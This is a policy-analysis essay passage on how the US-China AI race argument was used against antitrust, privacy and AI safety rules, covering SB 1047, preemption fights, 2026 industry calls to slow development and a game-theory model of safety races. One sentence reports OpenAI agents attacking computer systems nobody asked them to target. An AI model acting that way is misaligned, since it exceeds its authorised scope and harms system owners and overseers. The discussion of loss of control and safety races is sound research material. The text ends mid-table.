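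Congress could have met the first objection by denying access to companies that hostile governments control. Washington can already block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, which weakens the second objection. But no amendment could answer the objection about reach, because it applies to any law that would make these companies smaller. CCIA supports that objection with an NSCAI passage on how data and users help a few companies become entrenched, though the NSCAI saw such concentration as a threat.

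Two days after Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Bills Risk National Security, Tech-Funded Study Says* (2021) reported on the paper, twelve former national security officials made a similar case to the leaders of the House. They included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. They asked Congress to study the security effects before going further, and complained that the bills would restrict American companies but not Huawei, Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Politico found that all twelve had financial ties to big technology companies, directly or through organisations the companies funded.

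The bills' sponsors, who came from both parties, rejected the argument. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, said Facebook and Google had been making it for a very long time to avoid regulation, and that weak competition was itself a security threat because it slowed innovation. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) noted that the officials' letter ignored Beijing's campaign against its own technology giants. The same week, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators wanted to break up the payments app Alipay, roughly what Sandberg had said would not happen to Chinese companies.

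Outside groups then argued about the letter. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, said in October that following the letter's advice would turn domestic monopolists into "state-supported national champions". EFF, a digital-rights group, said that a company without competitors has little reason to innovate. The think tank ITIF, in its *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy* (2022), defended the officials and accused their critics of wrongly assuming that online platforms almost never put national security first.

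None of the four bills became law in that Congress. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act got furthest, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate. By July 2022 a *Washington Post* count had found fewer, and the Senate was running out of time, with a budget bill and protections for same-sex marriage ahead of the act, according to Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022). Fortune (2022) reported that the four companies and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they tried to stop the bill.

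CCIA's campaign against the bill, Don't Break What Works (2022), afterwards listed national security first among the concerns that had kept the bill from a vote. But the campaign also cited privacy, content moderation and inflation, and it had an incentive to believe that its own arguments had worked. Some senators may have withheld their votes because of China, but others had many unrelated reasons, including the money.

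### The federal privacy bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and given people rights over it. According to the AI Now Institute, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill could make American companies less competitive during what he called a global race with China to lead in AI.

A House committee nevertheless approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. It never reached the floor, mainly because of two disputes that had little to do with China. California's politicians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, did not want a federal law to override their state's privacy protections, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. These opponents wanted more regulation than the bill offered, so its failure should not be counted as a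 success for the race argument.

AI Now saw people starting to use the same argument against rules for AI itself. The SCSP, the NSCAI's private successor, wanted the United States to avoid the European Union's approach and use "non-regulatory approaches to governance", but did not clearly explain what those would be.

### What senators heard about AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined how witnesses and senators talked about AI when Congress first considered regulating it. The study covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony by theme. While grouping them, Leach wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that came up.

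Leach found three claims: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests ("AI nationalism"). Bill Dally of Nvidia told senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach argues that such talk makes criticism of the industry seem un-American.

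The quotations show that appeals to national rivalry came up and that senators from the majority party repeated some of them. Leach gives examples but no counts, so we can't tell how common the appeals were. Leach was also looking for ways industry shapes people's beliefs, and does not report having a second person code the same testimony. The size of the industry's presence is unclear too, because Leach reports that technology companies supplied ten of sixteen participants but also gives a total of 21 witnesses.

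Some of the examples also support different conclusions. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects AI-generated fakes, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". He thought China regulated too heavily, which is nearly the opposite of the usual claim that American rules would put companies at a disadvantage because China has none. Coons's remark is not an argument against regulation, and a senator could use it to support rules that make AI more compatible with democracy.

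The senators also did not simply accept what companies told them. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence. Congress did not adopt their plan. Dario Amodei had testified to them that July, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him as warning of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He used rivalry with China to oppose a pause in American development, which he said would only hand power to adversaries, but in the same testimony he asked for mandatory safety testing.

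### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to regulating the most powerful models. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused a catastrophe.

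OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener. The company said that the federal government should handle AI regulation because AI is important to American competitiveness and national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, many for fear that it would harm open models and start-ups.

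Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill looked only at a model's size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He did not rely on the argument about China. A governor may not give all his reasons in a veto message, and Newsom had a large local industry to consider. But a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If fear of losing to China had been decisive in 2024, it should have been at least as strong in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

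### The federal fight over state laws

After SB 1047, companies increasingly asked Washington to stop states from regulating AI. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that state rules could hurt the economy and "undermine" national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models.

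Two months later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into a large budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. No comprehensive federal law existed to replace the state rules. Arbel and Tokson collect some of the arguments for the ban. The leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", a lobbyist said that different laws in every state would slow the country down, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

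On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz joined the majority once a compromise had collapsed. Still, the ban failed despite powerful backing. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed it because they wanted to keep their own laws, including protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. They cared more about states' rights and specific harms than about a general warning about China.

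The executive branch was more receptive. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety. The White House's AI Action Plan, released three weeks after the Senate vote, told agencies to cut "red tape" and to consider how heavily a state regulated AI before giving it certain federal funds. It also told officials to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks, a change with no obvious connection to competition with China. By calling the plan "Winning the Race", the administration gave a single justification for policies it wanted for different reasons. The plan also kept some safety work, including government testing of advanced models for national security risks.

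Congress declined to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill in late 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that again described a race with adversaries. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with rules the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could keep theirs unless a court or Congress intervened. In May 2026, the White House postponed an executive order on AI oversight, so its effort to remove state rules was further along than its effort to supervise AI.

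Companies also used the argument in elections. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 to support candidates who favoured light national rules. It had more than $100 million from backers such as Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state safety law for advanced models. The group said that a patchwork of such laws would help China win the race for AI leadership.

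In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic takes the contest with China as seriously as any of its competitors does, so a company can believe in a race without opposing regulation.

### If every country deregulates

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri asks whether deregulating would help a country win the AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules now to get ahead and dealing with the risks later. The policy makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down enough to matter, and the security a country gains from leading exceeds the new dangers it creates by removing the rules.

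Abiri answers the first as Arbel and Tokson do, by arguing that leads in AI disappear quickly. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though America had far more computing power. A country that drops a safety rule therefore accepts a lasting risk in exchange for a few months' lead.

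The word "mutually" refers to each country dropping safety rules in response to the other. Suppose the United States stops requiring a safety test and gets its models out three months sooner. China then drops a similar test to catch up. Neither country is ahead any more, but both now have untested models, and the dangerous abilities of each country's models spread to the other and to everyone else.

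Abiri expects these dangers to grow over time. In the near term, he worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which labelling rules and legal liability could reduce. In the medium term, models could help small groups make biological weapons, especially if governments don't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, countries might rush to deploy AGI that nobody can control. At each stage, a country that gives up regulation gives up rules that would have protected its own people.

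The argument is strongest for dangers that a country's own models create. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen threatens the country that built it, whether or not China has a similar model. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from a rival, since American rules would not stop a criminal from downloading an unregulated Chinese model. It is also weaker if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because even a few months' lead could then be valuable.

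Abiri also has less evidence that countries relax their rules in response to each other. He infers Beijing's motives from speeches and changes to draft rules, because its internal debates are secret. The clearest change came in July 2023, when regulators softened their proposed rules for generative AI. Reuters said Beijing wanted to support the industry, but governments often support industries without a foreign rival in mind.

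*Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, reaches the same conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. It argues that the United States could adopt safety rules because it was far ahead of China. That argument is much weaker now that Chinese models are only months behind. Abiri's argument gets stronger as the gap narrows, because a country should give up less for a lead that is less likely to last.

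### What do the rules cost?

Opponents of regulation have good arguments that don't depend on China. Testing and paperwork take time and money. A company that offers one model nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, or satisfy several states whose rules conflict. Large companies can more easily hire lawyers to manage this than start-ups can. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers from innovating.

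Rules in other industries suggest these costs can be serious. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to research that Abiri cites. Ninety percent of the small banks in one survey said their compliance costs had risen, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. Abiri also agrees with the legal scholar Anu Bradford that Europe's data-protection law imposed real costs, particularly on small firms. Bradford thinks Europe's shortage of large technology companies owes much more to its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policies than to this law.

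Abiri's evidence that good rules can speed companies up is mixed. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The scheme cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and participants raised about 15 percent more money after joining. But a sandbox gives firms an easier way through existing rules, so its success does not show that the rules themselves are easy to comply with. IBM reports that adopting common standards for tracking data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58 percent. But IBM sells tools for governing AI, and it adopted the standards voluntarily.

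Drug regulation is a closer comparison, because the government checks products before they go on sale. The median American review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines. Abiri takes this as evidence that clear procedures save time, and they did. But a ten-month review of each new AI model would still be longer than the American lead over China on most recent estimates. Someone worried about the race could accept all his examples and still oppose such reviews.

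None of these figures measures what an AI safety law costs a frontier developer, and such laws vary widely. SB 53 mostly asks companies to publish and follow plans that several already had, which should take little time compared with training a model. A licensing system with a long queue could delay every release. The objection about small firms is also weak against laws that cover only the largest developers, though Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left smaller models out.

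In 2025, the House voted to ban state AI laws before a national standard existed. The complaint about conflicting state laws is a good reason to create that standard, but not to ban state laws first.

Regulation can also make customers more willing to use a technology. Navigating AI Risks gives the example of a 1974 law that limited how much cardholders could lose to credit card fraud. People trusted the cards more, and payment companies, which could no longer pass on the losses, began using neural networks to detect fraud, one of the technology's first commercial uses. The post adds that the Fukushima accident, which followed poor enforcement of safety rules, devastated Japan's nuclear industry. If the race is mainly about adoption, as the NSCAI and Sacks believe in their different ways, one serious AI accident could delay a country more than years of safety tests would.

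### China regulates AI too

The race argument against regulation usually assumes that China would not restrain its own companies. Navigating AI Risks quotes Schmidt telling an interviewer that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks complained that Biden had hampered American companies with his order without asking whether China would do the same, which Sacks said it "obviously" would not.

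China already had binding rules when Biden signed that order in October 2023. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must file details of their algorithms with the authorities, pass a security assessment, and make sure their models' output respects "core socialist values". Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

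The 2023 rules delayed at least one important product. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, the search company Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot to the public while regulators assessed it. He calls the measures "quite heavy-handed" and reports that some Chinese analysts feared they would slow domestic companies more than Western ones. Beijing had also accepted large economic losses before, when its 2021 crackdown on technology companies wiped about $1 trillion off their market value.

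The system became quicker with practice. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 generative AI services, and Abiri says most leading models were approved within weeks once companies knew which documents to submit. Regulators had also dropped two of the hardest requirements in their draft, a general license and the truth of all model output. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, describes China's approach as strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

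Abiri uses these rules as evidence both that China has weakened regulation to compete and that it regulates more than Americans think. Both can be true, since the final rules were lighter than the draft but stricter than anything in American federal law. Still, the first point weakens the second as a reply to Sacks, who could say that China regulates only as much as the race allows.

Opponents of American safety laws have a better reply, which is that China's rules are largely about political content and public order, while American proposals such as SB 1047 were mainly about catastrophic accidents and misuse. China's rules also exempt systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so a lab could train a dangerous model for internal use without the assessment that a public chatbot needs. China's example therefore doesn't prove that a country could adopt rules like those in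 SB 1047 without any disadvantage.

China's experience disproves the claim that any binding regulation means losing the race. Chinese labs went from far behind to within months of the American leaders while they had to register their models, submit to security assessments and censor what their chatbots produced. They might have narrowed the gap faster without those rules.

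## Does it matter that people who make the argument profit from it?

Companies have cited the race with China when asking for contracts, land, public money and lighter rules. Critics often conclude that the story is "self-serving" and that nobody should trust it. They may mean that the speaker doesn't believe the story, that the speaker's interests have distorted their judgment, or that the story benefits the speaker whether or not it is true. These accusations need different evidence and would justify different amounts of distrust.

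### Disbelief, bias and benefit

The most serious accusation is that people who make the race argument don't believe it, and this is also the hardest to prove. An American official came close to making that accusation by calling Sam Altman's 2017 warning of a Chinese AGI programme a sales pitch, but a sales pitch can be sincere. Proof would require something like a private message in which the speaker contradicts the public claim. Liu's article for Transformer, which collects many of the best examples of race talk, includes no evidence of that kind.

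People can be biased without being dishonest, because they tend to be less strict with evidence for a conclusion they like. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund invests in energy, chips and data centres, so he has a financial reason to overlook signs that AI progress is slowing. But he may have started the fund because he already believed his forecasts. Outsiders would see the same facts whether his investments influenced his views or resulted from them.

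A debate can also be biased even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 specialists think China is racing to AGI, and companies that benefit from this view hire those 20, fund their work and advertise their view. The public will then hear mostly from the 20, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 saying that the United States was in an AI race with China, and few people who doubt the race can afford a television campaign.

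Benefit is the easiest of the three to show but proves the least. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Dario Amodei believes what he says about AI's dangers, but argues that his proposals for addressing them all benefit Anthropic. Both could be true and the proposals could still be good.

### When a speaker's interest is evidence

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. His firm's investments don't show that he is wrong, and anyone can test the claim by looking at what China is doing and comparing that danger with AI's other risks.

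Some claims about the AI race are hard for outsiders to check. Only Anthropic knows exactly what its unreleased models can do, and outsiders depend heavily on the company for evidence that Chinese labs copied its released ones. Officials who cite secret intelligence about China also ask to be trusted. When listeners have to rely on the speaker's word, it is reasonable to ask what the speaker stands to gain.

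How much a statement should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks a claim about China has a 50 percent chance of being true, and a company that profits from the claim would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim from the company should raise the listener's confidence only to about 53 percent. Suppose instead that the speaker is a specialist with no stake, who would make the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the specialist should raise the listener's confidence from 50 percent to 80 percent.

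These figures are invented, but they illustrate the fallacy. The company's statement is very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. So a listener makes a mistake by lowering their estimate from 50 percent to 20 on learning that the company profits.

### Testing the people who promote the race

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real executive. But a listener can ask whether speakers keep their view when it goes against their interests, whether their requests follow from it, whether their actions fit it, and whether people without a stake agree.

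Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that two executives supported export controls at an Axios summit in September 2025. Anthropic's Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said only that the government is right to restrict exports of her company's most advanced chips. Her milder statement is better evidence of sincerity, because AMD loses sales to these controls, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese labs that need them. But the law already prevented those sales, and Su went on to argue for spreading American AI technology around the world.

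Anthropic's decision that same month to stop serving companies with majority Chinese ownership is stronger evidence, because it turned away paying customers. But the decision also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Anthropic's models, so the company benefited too.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's request for looser copyright limits follows from the premise of an AI race. The risk that Chinese labs will train on material American labs cannot use is a reason to give American companies access to it, but not necessarily for free. Congress could let them train on any published work for a set fee, much as American law already lets musicians record cover versions of songs. The race would justify free use only if the fees were high enough to slow development, or if finding millions of copyright owners took too long. American technology firms plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars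 a year on AI, so the fees would have to be enormous to affect which country leads. If neither is true, free use mostly transfers money from authors to AI companies.

Some requests have an even weaker connection to China. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that said California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". That would be true only if writing and following a safety plan delayed the largest American developers by more than their lead, and Chinese labs then stayed ahead.

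Axios called the race with China an "all-purpose card" that people can use to support almost any position. At Axios's summit, Senator Ted Cruz said that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. He had introduced a bill the previous week to let AI companies apply for looser rules. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for governing AI, said that America would fall behind if businesses and consumers didn't trust its safety framework. Both may be sincere, but the race probably had little to do with how they reached their positions.

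Mark Zuckerberg is a well-known example of apparent inconsistency. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. The change was convenient for him, but the two positions are compatible because a company can want to enter a market and also fear the firms already there. Facebook had more reason to fear them once it became clear that Beijing would not let it in.

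Critics make a similar complaint about Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI when it warned Congress about China's progress in AI, and who has reportedly had investment ties to China. How much this matters depends on the investments. A small holding through a large fund would be almost no evidence of his beliefs. A stake he chose in a Chinese AI company would be harder to explain, but it would count against only part of his argument. Expecting China to do well in AI is a good reason to invest there. It is harder to see why someone who believed that China's success would endanger the United States would help fund it.

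People without an obvious stake agree with some of the race story. Many international-relations scholars expected the United States and China to become rivals whatever technology companies said. The best-known version of this view, which He and Heeks describe, is Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace the leading one. Other scholars say that Allison chose his historical cases badly, but that dispute has little to do with who sells AI.

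The claim that Beijing is racing to AGI lacks the same kind of support. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, widely used and part of physical products. In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Specialists could all be wrong about a secretive government, but when the people who study China most closely doubt a claim, and companies that profit from it are among its loudest supporters, the claim needs better evidence than those companies' word.

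### Testing the critics

Critics have interests too. As Liu disclosed, Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Liu's article still criticises both companies and the foundation, which suggests that the money doesn't determine the coverage. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim (2026), also attacked Anthropic's policy work in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writing that a draft law from the company read as if its business interests had won out over its concern for safety.

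Transformer therefore does fairly well on the question of whether it had something to lose by publishing the article. But the foundation also wants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and fear of China is one of the main arguments against slowing AI down. An article that weakens this fear may both embarrass the foundation and help its mission.

Other critics have professional interests. Researchers who study catastrophic risk attract grants and attention when people think AI is dangerous. AI Now has built its reputation on criticizing large technology companies. Alvin Graylin, whose evidence supports much of the critics' case, built his career in American business in China, which becomes harder as the rivalry worsens. The critics' claim that China isn't racing to AGI is also useful to Nvidia, which could sell more chips if Washington believed it. If benefiting a company were enough to discredit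 a claim, it would discredit this one too.

But the amounts of money are very different. A researcher who changed their mind about China might lose a grant, while a chipmaker can gain or lose billions of dollars depending on export policy. Those with more money at stake deserve more suspicion, and they also buy more advertising.

Some critics conclude more than their premise supports. If China is not racing to AGI, fear of China is a bad reason to reject a safety law, but the law could still be a bad one. It is also inconsistent to dismiss what Amodei says about China as marketing and then quote his warnings about AI as an insider's confession. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, for example, that he named AI companies themselves as a risk and called this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. That remark goes against his interest more plainly than his support for chip controls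 does. But as AI Now points out, talk of AI's enormous power can also make the companies that build it look more important.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slower development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was improving much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

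Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei within nine hours. Musk had already signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei opposed a pause that year. He now says that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

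On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the labs, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence the same day.

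David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to govern. His argument is about fixed costs. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. A rule requiring the audit would then protect the large company from competition even if it also made AI safer.

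Sacks has invested in AI companies himself, but his argument should be judged on its merits, just as Amodei's should. Like other complaints about the burden on small firms, it is much weaker against rules that cover only a handful of frontier developers. Sacks accepted something close to this in October, when he discussed an earlier draft bill from Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. He objected that it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, start-ups will eventually cross a fixed threshold like that. Congress could raise it, but safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

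Hashim attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, so they could compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The draft required the court to consider the harm to the developer, but did not require it to consider the harm of releasing the model. It also overrode state laws on frontier AI. Hashim did think the draft was better than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on security and on AI that automates AI research.

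Sacks thought the draft regulated too much and Hashim thought it regulated too little, yet both thought it served Anthropic. These complaints are compatible, because a law could be expensive enough to burden small companies and still too weak to stop a large one, which is what regulatory capture would look like. The disagreement therefore doesn't make the accusation impossible to disprove, as it would be if any law, strict or weak, counted as proof of self-interest.

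Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, and that Anthropic was still working out how to turn newer ideas into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, because a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it is asking for. The November outline is tougher, at least in giving the government power to block training. The bill Anthropic lobbies for in 2027 will be better evidence of its priorities than either document.

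### Do the calls count against the charge?

The calls are evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that the companies talk about China only to avoid rules, but the companies could still be biased or stand to benefit. A slowdown that binds everyone hurts each company far less than slowing down alone. If four labs all slow by three months, whichever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal. Amodei wrote that coordination would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

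The companies also had political reasons to act. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Legislators wanted action before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Embedded evaluators and a short wait between models are mild compared with a ban.

Karpf proposes a harder test, which is whether an executive is worried enough to delay a stock market listing. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. By this test Altman looks more sincere than Amodei, although Karpf trusts Altman much less. But a company can have several reasons to delay a listing, so one costly act rarely proves that an executive is sincere.

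In September Sacks proposed his own test, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is unfair to anyone who thinks slowing down works only if competitors do it too. It also fits badly with his argument that same day that slowing down lets China catch up, since a voluntary delay would help China as much as a compulsory one.

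Anthropic then slowed down somewhat on its own. Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this substantial in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and was using its computers for the next stage. Another thought a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

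Karpf doubts that evaluators would be independent enough. If the labs paid them well, they would depend on the labs, and if they earned far less than the engineers beside them, they would want jobs at the labs. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can rely on the government's power to punish. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection by asking for a legal requirement, but the objection still applies to the evaluators now working under voluntary agreements.

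Amodei still makes the race argument. He wants to keep export controls and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Critics could reasonably see this as a convenient limit, since Anthropic helps to estimate the lead. But Amodei's estimate leaves more room for a slowdown than the one from Graylin, a critic. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, while Graylin put the gap at two or three months that spring.

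## Does racing make AI less safe?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and at least one has already weakened a safety promise because of it. Most of the documented pressure comes from other companies, not from China. It is harder to say whether racing makes a disaster more likely overall, because supporters of racing argue that a developer with a long lead has time to be careful.

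### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster.

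For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

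Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at total safety if µ/(en) is above 1.

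If µ is 1 and two teams have maximum enmity, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If their enmity halves, both choose total safety. With five teams and maximum enmity, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A higher µ makes the race safer, because the teams' capabilities then tend to be further apart and reducing safety is less likely to change who wins.

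Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. If the two bitter rivals each learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

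The harmful information in the model is about capability, so this is not an argument against letting outsiders inspect a lab's safeguards. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The model assumes that taking precautions slows a team down, so it cannot show that this happens in real AI development. Teams in the model also can't get ahead by hiring people or buying chips. But the model does show why beliefs about losing matter so much. A team that expects an AI disaster to kill everyone should have low enmity, since almost any rival's victory would be better than extinction, and the model predicts that such a team will be careful. The danger comes from teams that think losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster, which is the claim in the most alarming versions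 of the race narrative.

Some people who promote the race have warned that it could make AI less safe. In a 2025 paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### When would a state do better to race?

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the best choice depends on the danger. Two states can each race or be cautious. Winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth 20, and a disaster is worth −200 to both. If both are cautious, each gets 70. If both race, the probability of disaster is p, and if there is no disaster, each is equally likely to win. If only one races, the probability of disaster is p/2, and if there is no disaster, the racing state wins.

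If both states race, each can expect 60 − 260p. If only one races, it can expect 100 − 150p and its cautious rival can expect 20 − 110p.

| Probability of disaster if both race (p) | Both are cautious | You race, rival is cautious | You are cautious, rival races | Both race | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 85 | 9 | 34 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 25% | 70 | 62.5 | −7.5 | −5 | Do what the rival does |
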